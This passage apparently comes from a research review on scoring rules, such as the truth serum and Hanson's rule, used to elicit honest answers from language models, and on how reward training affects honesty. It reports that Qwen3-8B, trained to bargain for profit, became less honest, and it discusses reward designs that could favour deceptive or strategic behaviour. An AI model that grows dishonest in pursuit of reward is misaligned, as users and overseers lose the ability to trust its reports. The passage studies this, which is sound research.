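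Training changes a model's parameters so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more common, even if the model doesn't understand the rule behind the reward or know about it. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for profit, it became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. Qiu and colleagues did not train the participants on the scores in most of their tests. Those tests show that the scores can often detect deception, but not that expecting to be scored makes a model honest.

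Mytsyk and colleagues prove that sycophantic answers earn less on average in large groups, but they point out that this doesn't prove training will make a model honest. The outcome depends partly on how the model behaves at the start. Under the truth serum, a model that always gives the opposite of its true answer earns as much as an honest one. But an ordinary model starts close to honesty, and any mixture of the two habits earns less than either alone, so training is unlikely to teach it to always give the opposite answer. An organiser can change a reward stated in a prompt from one task to the next, but a model trained under one rule may keep behaving as if that rule still applied.

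When an agent reports more than once, the behaviour that training favours also depends on which payments the trainer adds together. If the reward for each forecast is only the payment for that move, training favours the behaviour of a myopic agent, for which honesty is best under Hanson's rule. Rewarding the total profit from a whole market also favours waiting whenever waiting increases that profit, even if nobody tells the model to plan ahead.
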